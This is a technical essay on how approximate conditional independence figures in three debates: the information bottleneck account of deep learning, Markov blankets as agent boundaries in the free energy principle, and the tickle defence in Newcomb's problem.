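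Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this randomness spreads the weights out like diffusion and so compresses the layers. They believed this compression was largely why deep learning avoids overfitting, and reported that the trained layers lay close to the bottleneck optimum. But in networks they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase greatly reduced the layers' information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting in those networks largely to compression.

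They also suggested that later layers trade some prediction for more compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that this is impossible in a network that makes no errors, because every layer of such a network must carry all H(Y) bits of information about the label. The trade-off must also be small in a task like this one, where the input leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label. A network that always chose the more likely label would be wrong at most 0.5% of the time, and its layers could differ by at most about 0.05 bits in their information about the label.

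### The counter-experiments

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with tanh. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different method to estimate information.

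The difference can be explained with a single neuron. Suppose it multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. With a moderate weight, its outputs spread across many of the 30 bins. If they filled all 30 evenly, the binned output would have 4.9 bits of information about the input. With a very large weight, nearly all outputs fall into the two end bins, which leaves about 1 bit. The estimate rises and then falls as the weight grows. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so a larger weight keeps spreading the outputs for positive inputs further apart.

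Saxe and colleagues also tested whether diffusion causes the compression. When they calculated each update from the full training set, which removes the randomness between batches, the tanh network compressed about as much as before. The two phases in the weight updates also appeared in networks that did not compress. Both results are strong evidence against diffusion as the explanation.

Part of the original idea survived. In a task where only some of the inputs mattered, the hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant ones even though its total information about the input, I(X;T), rose. This loss happened while the network was fitting the labels, with no separate phase afterwards.

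Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, responded with estimators that adapt to the network's activity, and again reported compression. But a better estimator cannot establish whether training compresses I(X;T) in a network without noise, because the true value there does not depend on training.

### Information that cannot fall

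If the input to such a network is continuous, I(X;T) is generally infinite. If there are finitely many inputs, a tanh layer gives each a different output for almost every choice of weights, so I(X;T) equals H(X). For 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits before, during and after training. This happens because a continuous variable can carry information in digits too far past the decimal point to matter, which is also why conditional independence is so hard to test.

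The curves in the original experiment must therefore have measured something else. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the result depends on bin size, and that the curves converge to 12 bits when the bins are small enough.

Adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and use, makes the question meaningful, because I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights. A little noise barely affects performance. On MNIST, networks without noise made an average of 50 errors on 10,000 validation images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the average to 51, and 0.5 raised it to 2,200.

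The tanh network from the original experiment did compress with noise of 0.005, and it classified 97% of test cases correctly. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained it with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most neurons from saturating. Compression almost disappeared, and accuracy was 98%. In the network that compressed, the loss on test data began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two of the layers were still compressing. A network can therefore generalise well without compressing, though two small networks are not enough to rule out every link between compression and generalisation.

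Goldfeld and colleagues traced the compression to clustering: outputs for inputs of the same class move together until the noise blurs them. In a small example, a single neuron receives the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, and only 3 belongs to the second class. Training first separates the four outputs and then pushes the first three together. If the inputs are equally likely, the output carries 2 bits when all four values are distinct and 0.81 bits when the first three have merged. A network with leaky ReLU neurons, which never level off, also compressed, so compression does not require neurons to saturate, contrary to what Saxe and colleagues had concluded.

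Even in noisy networks, the amount of compression depends on the noise level. When Goldfeld and colleagues raised the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 in the tanh network, the outputs still clustered, but I(X;T) fell only slightly because the larger noise had already blurred neighbouring outputs before they clustered. A claim that a layer has compressed its input therefore means little without the noise level or bin size.

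### Compression and generalisation in recent work

Later studies have not restored the two-phase picture. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) tracked a noisy convolutional network and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of smaller phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear compression phases, including in ReLU networks, but uses a different definition of the bottleneck. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) summarises the evidence on the original version as showing that networks can generalise well without clear compression and can also compress while generalising poorly.

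Researchers still use the objective. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a form of it to the training loss. This forces compression, so the method does not depend on whether ordinary training compresses. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the bottleneck loss with β = 1 at every epoch to see how compression relates to generalisation. At β = 1, a representation that contains no information has the lowest possible loss, so a low loss is a good sign only if the network also predicts well.

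I(X;T) also does not measure how much the network had to memorise. Suppose a network stores 50,000 random labels drawn from ten classes, and its last layer outputs the stored label for each input. That layer carries at most 3.3 bits about the input, which looks like excellent compression, but the stored table contains about 166,000 bits and is useless for new inputs.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, deal with this by treating the encoder φ, the map from inputs to representations, as a random variable that depends on the training data. If Xᵐ is the set of m training inputs and Zᵐ the set of their representations, the chain rule gives

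I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ|φ) + I(Xᵐ;φ)

The first term on the right is the usual bottleneck measure for a given encoder. The second is the information that the encoder contains about the training inputs. Kawaguchi and colleagues had already added a similar term to the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues describe the result as the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the bottleneck. They prove that this extra term is at most the expected number of bits needed to store the network's parameters, if these have finite precision.

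The description length of the trained parameters is hard to calculate directly, so they bound it with a quantity called prequential regret. To compute it, they train the network on the first part of the data, score its predictions for the next block, add that block to the training data, and repeat until all the data has been used. The regret is the total log-loss of these predictions minus the log-loss of the fully trained network on the same data. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length. A short description limits the generalisation error with high probability.

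On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs, the correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap was above 0.9. This supports the compression theory less than it seems to, because the network predicts each block's labels before training on that block, so the regret already partly measures performance on new data. The theorem is more informative because it links generalisation to the description length of the parameters, whether or not I(X;T) falls during training.

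## Markov blankets as boundaries of agents

We must first know which variables belong to an agent before we can judge whether a memory or a bottleneck serves it well. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses Markov blankets to identify these variables. According to the principle, we can describe any system with a Markov blanket, such as a cell or a brain, as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings.

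### From a blanket to beliefs

The principle concerns systems that change continuously under fixed dynamics and random noise. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, reconstruct the argument in order to criticise it. In outline:

1. The variables split into external states E, sensory states S, active states A and internal states N. Inside and outside influence each other only through S and A, which together form the blanket B.
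2. The system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of each configuration stays constant.
3. In the steady state, B screens off N from E.
4. Each blanket state b has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and a smooth map leads from the first to the second. The internal states can therefore stand for a belief q about the external ones.
5. On average, the system moves in the direction that reduces its free energy.
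6. The system therefore behaves as if it were doing approximate Bayesian inference about the outside.

The free energy in step 5 is

F = −log p(b) + D( q(e) ‖ p(e|b) )

where the first term is the surprise of the blanket state and the second is the KL divergence between the belief and the correct posterior.

Step 3 is the one that demands exact conditional independence. F is never below the surprise, whether or not screening-off is exact, because KL divergence is never negative. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, points out that exactness matters for reading this bound as a belief about the outside. If screening-off is only approximate, the internal states contain information about E that p(e|b) leaves out. The average amount is

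average of D( p(e|b,n) ‖ p(e|b) ) = I(E;N|B)

which is just the leftover dependence. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of ε nats in step 3 changes the posterior probabilities by at most √(ε/2) on average. Small leaks therefore do little harm at this step. The more serious objections are that step 3 does not follow from step 1, and that steps 4 and 5 establish less than they seem to.

### Separate wiring does not guarantee a blanket

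In his early papers, Friston treated the lack of direct influence in step 1 as if it produced the independence in step 3. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, gave counterexamples showing that neither implies the other.

The implication fails in a small system of four variables, E, S, N and A. Each decays towards zero at rate 1, receives independent noise of equal strength, and responds with strength c to the variable before it. If they form a closed loop, E → S → N → A → E, with c = 0.5, then S and A together screen off N from E exactly. Removing the arrow from A to E means that actions no longer affect the outside. Inside and outside then have one less connection, but S and A no longer screen off N from E, because N reflects earlier values of S, which carry information about E that the current values of S and A lack.

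This matches what Aguilera and colleagues found in weakly coupled linear systems, where the conditions held only in a very narrow range of parameters and required a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in living things. But a condition that fails for almost all parameter values can still nearly hold for many of them. In the cut loop, the leftover dependence is 0.000005 nats for c = 0.5, 0.0003 nats for c = 1 and 0.04 nats for c = 3. The narrow range is therefore a strong objection to the exact theorem but a weak one to an approximate version for weakly coupled systems.

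Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied by working out when the implication does hold. They split the system's average motion into a part that counters the spreading effect of noise and a part that circulates without changing the steady state. Let the matrix Q describe the circulation, and let H be the inverse of the covariance matrix of a Gaussian steady state. If N has no direct influence on E, then the two are independent given the other variables exactly when

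Σ Q(E,i) · H(i,N) = 0

where i runs over every variable except E. Heins and Da Costa concede that this does not hold in general. They expect it to be common in large systems with local interactions, because most entries of Q and H are then zero.

The sum is zero if no circulation crosses between the groups of variables. Friston's later work adds restrictions of this kind, but they can be too strong. Biehl and colleagues showed that one version, combined with step 1, stops the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones and the active states from directly influencing the external ones. It is then hard to justify calling them senses and actions. A more recent version allows circulation between external and sensory states and between active and internal states. Aguilera and colleagues reply that it is unclear how to derive the free energy in step 5 from that version.

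### Inference on average

Step 4 is easy to satisfy. In the controller without sun, the heating runs on 90% of days with a "cold" reading and 10% of days with a "mild" one, and the weather is cold on the same percentages of those days. The average heating for each reading can therefore be mapped to the chance of cold. If the relay were so bad that the heating rates were 51% and 49%, the map would still exist, with 51% mapped to a 90% chance of cold and 49% to a 10% chance. But the heating on any given day would carry only 0.0003 bits about the reading. Because the map relates averages, we may learn almost nothing from it about what the inside registers on a particular occasion.

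Biehl and colleagues found a related problem in the original version of step 5, which asserted that a suitable belief q, depending only on the internal states, always exists. They constructed a system in which no such q exists. If q may also depend on the blanket states, the assertion becomes trivial, because one can set q equal to the correct posterior. Newer versions associate the belief with the most likely internal state for each blanket state, as in step 4. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a substantially different interpretation of the theory.

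Aguilera and colleagues also object to the new version, because it treats the rate at which an average state changes as if it were the average of the rates of change at a given blanket state. The two generally differ, even in linear systems, because the average of the rates ignores how the system got there. Friston and colleagues have since proposed that the Bayesian interpretation "emerges only in expectation". Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one organism will do.

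In the earlier example of persistent weather, suppose today's reading is "cold". A controller that remembers yesterday's reading puts the chance of cold at 96% or 76%, depending on what that reading was. A belief that depends only on today's blanket state averages over yesterday's reading, so it has to be 90% in both cases.

### One instant and whole histories

The controller with a memory also shows that a blanket at one instant differs from a blanket over time. Conditioning on today's reading leaves 0.064 bits of dependence between the stored reading and today's weather. But if nothing inside the controller affects the weather, the complete series of readings screens off everything inside from the weather exactly. Sakthivadivel (2026), in *The Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics of Markov Interacting Particles*, proves a general version of this. Conditioning on the blanket's whole history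 can remove a dependence that returns when we condition only on its present value, because that averages over all the histories with that value.

Conversely, a boundary can look perfect in tests at single instants even though information leaks through it over time. Suppose someone outside tosses a fair coin every day, and a leak copies each result into the system one day late. On any given day, the inside holds yesterday's result, which is independent of today's toss outside. Over a year, though, the two histories share 364 bits.

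Sakthivadivel measures the failure over time by the leftover dependence between whole histories,

G = I(history of E ; history of N | history of B)

and divides it by the elapsed time to get a rate. G is zero if the outside drives only the sensors, the inside drives only the actuators, all noise sources are independent, and inside and outside start out independent given the blanket. If both sides drive the same blanket variable, its history can make them dependent, just as knowing whether two coins match links the coins.

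The total can be large even when the rate is tiny. Suppose that at each step one internal and one external variable are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.1 given the blanket. For normal variables with correlation r,

I = −½ ln(1 − r²)

which here is 0.005 nats. An observer who sees both variables once, and has to guess whether they came from this system or from one with an exact blanket, will be right about 52% of the time. If every step leaks that much fresh information, 1,000 steps leak 5 nats, enough to single out one of about 150 equally likely possibilities. The same observer, watching all 1,000 steps, will be right about 94% of the time.

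Some leaks don't add up like this. If the correlation comes from one fixed hidden bit that affects both sides, the total cannot exceed 1 bit, however long the system runs. An agent may also forget what leaked in, just as mixing removes errors from a belief, so its present state can contain little of the 5 nats. A small leak per step is therefore good evidence that the agent's next decision is nearly independent of the outside given its senses, but not that its whole history was.

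### Weak blankets in large systems

Few real boundaries block all direct influence between inside and outside. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) notes that X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses. Critics can argue from such cases that the free energy principle does not apply to some interesting systems, because it requires a Markov blanket and they have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the inference but denies that these systems lack blankets, partly by relaxing exact blankets to "soft" ones.

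Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, made this precise. The blanket index adds up the sums from Heins and Da Costa's condition over all pairs of internal and external variables, and a system has a weak blanket if its index is small. To compare systems of different sizes, the paper divides each sum by its largest possible value. In a system of n variables, the probability that the result exceeds δ for a given pair is then less than

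2 · exp( −(n − 1)δ² / 2 )

For 1,001 variables and δ = 0.1, that is 1.3%. The proof treats the terms of each sum as independent random quantities with mean zero and a fixed bound on their size.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes from this result that blankets are rare in small systems, such as those that Aguilera and colleagues studied, but ubiquitous in large ones. That conclusion goes further than the theorem. A sum of 10,000 terms, each randomly +1 or −1, is typically about 100 in size, which is 0.01 of its maximum. With a million terms, the ratio falls to 0.001 but the sum grows to about 1,000, and conditional independence depends on the sum, not on the ratio. The terms may well be smaller in large physical systems, but the theorem does not establish this, and Sakthivadivel acknowledges having proved only "relative" blanketedness.

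Large systems also have many more pairs of variables through which information can leak. Suppose there are 1,000 internal and 1,000 external variables. Given the blanket, the variables within each group are independent of one another, but every internal variable has a correlation of 0.01 or −0.01 with every external one. Each internal-external pair shares about 0.00005 nats of information, but the two groups as a whole share more than 50 nats. Most pairs can therefore be nearly independent even when a lot of information leaks across the boundary.

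Simulations provide little support for the optimists' view. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), by Aguilera, Heins and two colleagues, reports simulations of a pair of coupled chaotic systems and a network of interacting spins. Sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either. The network also tended to be further from having a blanket the further it was from thermal equilibrium, and all living things are far from equilibrium.

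### One boundary or many

*A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) states the standard result that a variable in a Bayesian network has only one minimal exact blanket if the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. A minimal approximate blanket may not be unique, as the example of the two accurate weather sensors showed.

Pearson's test case, a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse, has a family of near-blankets. The chemicals form spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson measured the average concentration of one chemical in each spot's core and in a ring just outside the spot, and found 0.075 nats of mutual information between them. Conditioning on the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge, the obvious candidate for a blanket, raised the dependence to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between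 the concentrations on the two sides, so once it is fixed, each side is informative about the other. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the dependence only from 0.075 to 0.061 nats.

Thicker boundaries worked much better. Pearson conditioned on the flow and on a summary of a band around each spot, then measured the dependence between the core and a ring beyond the band:

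| Width of band (pixels) | Dependence left around spots (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.092 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 24 | 0.000 |

Someone who tolerates 0.1 nats of remaining dependence would put the outer limit of the boundary 8 pixels from the spot, whose radius is about 21 pixels. Someone who tolerates 0.01 nats would put it 24 pixels away. Every wider band that Pearson tried also left at most 0.005 nats, so the data give no reason to choose one of them as the boundary. Bands around empty patches of the same size also worked, and needed to extend only 16 pixels. We should expect approximate screening-off for almost any region in a medium with short-range interactions, so it does not distinguish the spots as agents. These figures concern averages over regions, so they do not rule out an exact blanket made of other variables.

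In a related objection, recounted by Pearson, the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature confuses a blanket read off a probability distribution with a boundary that constrains how inside and outside physically influence each other. The heating controller's blanket in a Bayesian network included the fuel level, although the tank is not part of the controller's surface. The fuel level was included because of how the model represents the radiator, and a model with different variables would have a different blanket. One reply is that a general theory of agents need not give each agent a single boundary. That is reasonable, but it requires giving up the claim that the statistics alone determine where an agent ends.

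Software can now search for blankets in data. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), by Beck and Ramstead, attributes many of the criticisms to the literature's focus on static blankets. It argues that these are a poor fit for flames and organisms, whose boundaries move. Their algorithm labels each observed element as environment, blanket or interior, and the labels can change over time. With 20 elements, there are about 3.5 billion possible labellings at each moment. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the method to a cup, whose surface is the blanket, and notes that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data most support, without guidance about what that blanket should mean.

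The algorithm's model sets all direct influence between environment and interior to zero. This makes the search practical, but the model cannot represent even a small direct influence. The zeros also do not guarantee screening-off, because environment and interior may both influence the same blanket variable.

### Boundaries defined by leakage

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, starts from approximation instead. In Critch's series of online essays on boundaries, a living system has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from the rest of the world. The boundary has a passive part, roughly its perceptions, and an active part, roughly its actions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains the two leaks that Critch measures, infiltration and exfiltration. In the notation used above, with primes for the next time step, they are

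infiltration = I( N′, A′ ; E | N, A, S )

exfiltration = I( E′, S′ ; N | E, A, S )

Infiltration is the information about the outside that enters the system's next state without passing through its senses. Exfiltration is the information about the inside that leaves the system without passing through its actions. Critch aggregates each over time. The choice of aggregate matters because a system that leaks 0.005 nats at each of 1,000 steps has a maximum leak of 0.005 nats but a total leak of 5 nats.

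These definitions work well for the earlier examples. The controller with a memory has no infiltration, because its next state depends only on its present state, its reading and its own noise. The leak that copies coin tosses a day late has an infiltration of 1 bit a day, although a test at single instants does not detect it. If each day's weather is unrelated to the previous day's, the sunlit controller has an infiltration of 0.031 bits a day, equal to its leftover dependence.

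Infiltration still depends on the conditions of measurement. If a fault leaves the sunlit controller's sensor stuck on "cold", the same wiring lets in 0.147 bits a day, almost five times as much. Calling a boundary robust would require measuring the leaks under the faults and disturbances the system might meet, as well as in normal operation.

Low leakage alone would not distinguish a chemical spot from an empty patch, because a thick enough band around either one screens off its interior from its surroundings. Critch therefore also requires that the boundary and interior together make decisions that keep the boundary in place. This rules out an empty patch, but it depends on a definition of decision-making, which the two measures of leakage do not provide.

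## Screening-off in Newcomb's problem

An agent's act can be evidence about things the act does not affect. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should count that evidence when it chooses. One attempt to settle the dispute relies on screening-off. With the usual prizes, this attempt can fail even when less than a millionth of a bit of dependence remains.

### Two theories of choice

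Evidential decision theory evaluates an act A by the outcomes one should expect on learning that the agent has done A, so it weights each possible state of the world S by P(S|A). Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. If the agent has no influence over the states, the causal weight of each state is P(S) for every act.

In *Smoking Lesion*, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and it accounts for the whole correlation between them. Abstaining does not remove the lesion, so causal decision theory recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it. But smoking is bad news because it is evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining. The philosopher David Lewis called such advice "an irrational policy of managing the news".

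In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Huttegger (2023) calculates in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that if the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected value under evidential theory is $900,000 for taking only the opaque box and $101,000 for taking both. Causal theory recommends taking both, because that adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

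### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that evidential theory gives the causal verdict after all, provided that the agent knows itself well enough. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". Someone who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. Eells extended this from cravings to the agent's beliefs and desires in general, which he called a "metatickle". The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

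1. The act and the state are correlated because they have a common cause.
2. Given the common cause, the act is no further evidence about the state, whatever the agent knows about itself.
3. The common cause influences a rational agent's act only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
4. The agent knows its beliefs and desires, and accepts the other premises.
5. The agent's self-knowledge T therefore screens off its act from the common cause, and so from the state: P(S|A,T) = P(S|T).
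6. Both theories now use the same probabilities, so both recommend smoking and taking two boxes.

Eells's 1982 version assumed that the common cause screens off its effects from each other exactly. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend evidential theory without that assumption. The step to the first conclusion also tolerates error well. If C is the common cause, the chain rule gives

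I(A;S|T) ≤ I(A;C|T) + I(A;S|C,T)

so the leftover dependence between act and state is at most the sum of the errors in the premises. This is proportional degradation with a multiple of 1. The harder question is how much leftover dependence the final verdict can tolerate.

### The threshold

Let M be the large prize and K the small one. For an agent with self-knowledge T, evidential theory gives the values

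V(one box) = M · P(million | one box, T)

V(two boxes) = M · P(million | two boxes, T) + K

One box therefore has the higher value exactly when

P(million | one box, T) − P(million | two boxes, T) > K/M

If the predictor is right with probability p whichever act the agent chooses, the left side is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Evidential theory then recommends one box when

p > ½ · (1 + K/M)

For prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold for p is 0.5005, where p is the predictor's accuracy given everything the agent knows about itself. A predictor that is right about 90% of people may do no better than chance from the viewpoint of someone who knows everything the predictor knew.

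To convert this into leftover dependence, suppose that T leaves both acts equally likely. The contents of the opaque box then have an entropy of 1 bit before the agent acts and h(p) bits afterwards, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. The leftover dependence is 1 − h(p). Writing r for K/M and expanding around p = ½, we get

1 − h(½(1 + r)) ≈ r² / (2 ln 2)

With r = 0.001 this is 0.00000072 bits, or about 7 ten-millionths of a bit. The sunlit heating controller had 43,000 times as much.

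| Small prize, if the large one is $1,000,000 | Accuracy above which evidential theory recommends one box | Leftover dependence at that accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| $100,000 | 0.55 | 0.0072 |
| $10,000 | 0.505 | 0.000072 |
| $1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.00000072 |

For fixed prizes, then, the tickle defence does not need exact screening-off. But cutting the small prize to a tenth of its size reduces the tolerable leftover dependence a hundredfold, and no positive amount is tolerable for all prizes. Likewise, in the smoking lesion problem, if cancer is 1,000 times as bad as smoking is pleasant, evidential decision theory recommends abstaining whenever smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than 0.1 percentage points.

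Near the threshold, the choice matters little by evidential theory's own standard, as expected from the general bound on decisions from almost sufficient summaries. At an accuracy of 0.501, taking both boxes lowers the evidential value by only $1,000, from $501,000 to $500,000. By causal theory's standard, following evidential theory's advice loses nothing below the threshold and $1,000 at any accuracy above it.

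The figure of 7 ten-millionths of a bit also assumes that the agent is undecided. Suppose instead that, given its self-knowledge, an agent has only a one in ten million chance of taking one box, and that the predictor is still right 90% of the time whichever act the agent chooses. The leftover dependence is then 0.00000025 bits, about a third of the threshold. But the two acts still have evidential values of $900,000 and $101,000, so evidential theory recommends taking one box. The leftover dependence is small because it is an average, and the strong dependence shows up only in a rare case, as with the rare flag. The defence requires the probability of the million to be nearly the same given either act, and this can fail even when an agent is almost certain what it will do.

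### Whether self-knowledge is good enough

Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He replied that decision theory should also guide partly rational agents. Something other than beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also attacked the tickle defence in *Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong* (1983). More recently, Isaacs and Levinstein's *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* starts from the view that we are not perfectly reliable at identifying our own credences, utilities and available acts.

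In a simple model, an agent is equally likely to be inclined towards one box or two, and it follows this inclination nine times in ten. The predictor detects the inclination perfectly, while the agent detects it by introspection, with occasional errors. Evidential theory then recommends taking both boxes only if introspection is wrong less than about once in 8,900 times. If it is wrong once in a hundred times, taking one box has an evidential value about $81,000 higher than taking both.

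Huttegger answers Lewis that every theory of rational choice idealises. Causal theory, for instance, asks the agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be too hard for a real agent. On this view, we should judge the theories as guides by comparing their best versions. This reply is fair for ideal agents but less convincing for nearly ideal ones, because in Newcomb's problem an agent can know itself very well and still be on the wrong side of the threshold.

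### Deliberation that screens off

Jeffrey held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation. By then the agent has taken its own inclinations into account, so the act should add no evidence about the prediction. Whether deliberation reaches such a state depends on how it proceeds.

Huttegger describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent assigns a probability x to taking both boxes. The agent raises x while taking both boxes has the higher evidential value and lowers x while taking one box does. As the agent approaches certainty about which act it will take, the difference between the probability of the million given taking one box and its probability given taking both shrinks to zero.

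Suppose the gap is 3.2 · x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided. An agent that starts there moves towards taking one box. At x = 0.0003 the gap has fallen to 0.001, the two acts have equal value, and deliberation stops. The agent is then 99.97% sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent with this gap becomes certain of taking both boxes only if it starts more than 99.97% sure of doing so.

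In 1984 Eells replied with a different model, in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide and avoids indecision late in deliberation. He argued that such an agent takes both boxes. Huttegger objects that a preference for quick decisions is not part of evidential theory, and that Eells had therefore proposed a new theory. It is also unclear why urgency should favour two boxes over one.

Huttegger's own model keeps Skyrms's rule for x, but the gap shrinks for a different reason: the agent keeps learning about itself, even when the two acts look equally good. The agent may move towards taking one box at first, but it later reverses direction and becomes certain of taking both. If each round of reflection halved a gap of 0.8, the gap would be 0.0008 after ten rounds, and taking both boxes would have the higher value from then on. As Huttegger notes, screening-off only has to become strong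 enough for the agent to reverse direction.

The agent never switches to two-boxing if the gap stays above 0.001. This could happen if the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by reflection. Huttegger concedes that such cases are possible and says the agent in them lacks "integrity", because something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule affects its choice. With these prizes, integrity is a strict requirement, since a hidden influence that leaves a gap of just 0.2 percentage points is enough to change the verdict.

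Sobel argues in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that deliberation may not settle on the right act even if it removes all the misleading evidence. With that evidence removed, evidential and causal decision theory are sure to agree if the right act is better in every state, as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. In other problems the right act depends on how probable the states are, and deliberation can change those probabilities as it removes the evidence. Because of a symmetry assumption, deliberation in Huttegger's simplest model always ends with a 50% probability that the million is there. This doesn't change the right act in Newcomb's problem, but it could lead to the wrong act in a problem where the probabilities matter.

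### Agents that know their own strategy

Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealised reasoning agents, have applied similar arguments to agents that can inspect their own code. Demski (2017), in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, uses a Bayesian network in which the act has a single parent, the agent's strategy, which assigns a probability to each possible act. If the agent knows its strategy, its act gives no further evidence about anything that shaped the strategy, including whatever the predictor examined. Causal and evidential decision theory then allow the same strategies, and both recommend taking both boxes.

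Demski also considers an agent that knows the logarithm of each act's probability only to within ε, and points out that this still limits the evidence an act can give. We can calculate the limit for Newcomb's problem. The worst case is roughly a predictor that distinguishes perfectly between two equally likely strategies, which take one box with probabilities ½(1 + ε) and ½(1 − ε). The probability of the million is then higher by ε given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The largest tolerable relative error is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, so an agent that knows its own probabilities to within 0.1% of their values can only just rely on the defence.

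The theorem assumes that nothing except the strategy influences the act, so it excludes a predictor that can foresee the agent's random choices. Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) calls this the hardest remaining assumption to accept. Demski also became less optimistic about the general approach because it can't represent XOR blackmail, in which a reliable predictor sends a letter demanding money only if either the recipient's house has termites or the recipient will pay, but not both. Paying is then evidence that there are no termites, though it doesn't affect whether there are any.

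Another post by Demski, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, argues that the original smoking lesion problem is inconsistent, because agents who follow evidential decision theory would not be inclined to smoke. It replaces the smokers with robots that cannot introspect. Each robot uses its own preferences to choose, but its beliefs contain no information about them. Half of the robots gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and a robot loses 100 units when it is destroyed.

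Suppose all robots smoke at random at least 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers smoked no more than that, smoking would be no evidence of being on the hunter's list, and under evidential theory they would choose to smoke. If they smoked much more, the evidence would be strong enough that they would choose not to. They settle at about 1.5%, where a robot that smokes is 10 percentage points more likely to be on the list, matching the ratio of 10 to 100 in the payoffs. On average, a robot's act provides less than 0.0004 bits of information about whether it is on the list, yet smoke-lovers forgo a harmless pleasure about 98.5% of the time.

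### Why causal theory ignores the leftover

If the million is in the opaque box with probability m, causal theory values taking one box at mM and taking both at mM + K, a difference of K for every m. The calculation doesn't use the probability of the million given the act, so any remaining dependence between the two cannot affect it. Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, accordingly holds that causal theory needs no extra screening procedure to avoid counterexamples. A possible rationale, from *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, is that agents often cannot condition on everything that influences their decisions, and causal theory cuts the links that such knowledge would have screened off.

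Critics answer that an agent who ignores the remaining correlation between choice and prediction discards information and wins less money as a result. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers win $900,000 on average and two-boxers win $101,000. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory without trying to make it always agree with causal decision theory. He uses the tickle defence for cases like the smoking lesion, but regards the difference in winnings as a strong argument for taking one box in the standard Newcomb problem.

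Causal theorists reply that the predictor gave one-boxers and two-boxers different boxes, and that anyone facing a given pair of boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, evidential theory manages the wrong kind of news because it does not separate out good news about what nature has provided.

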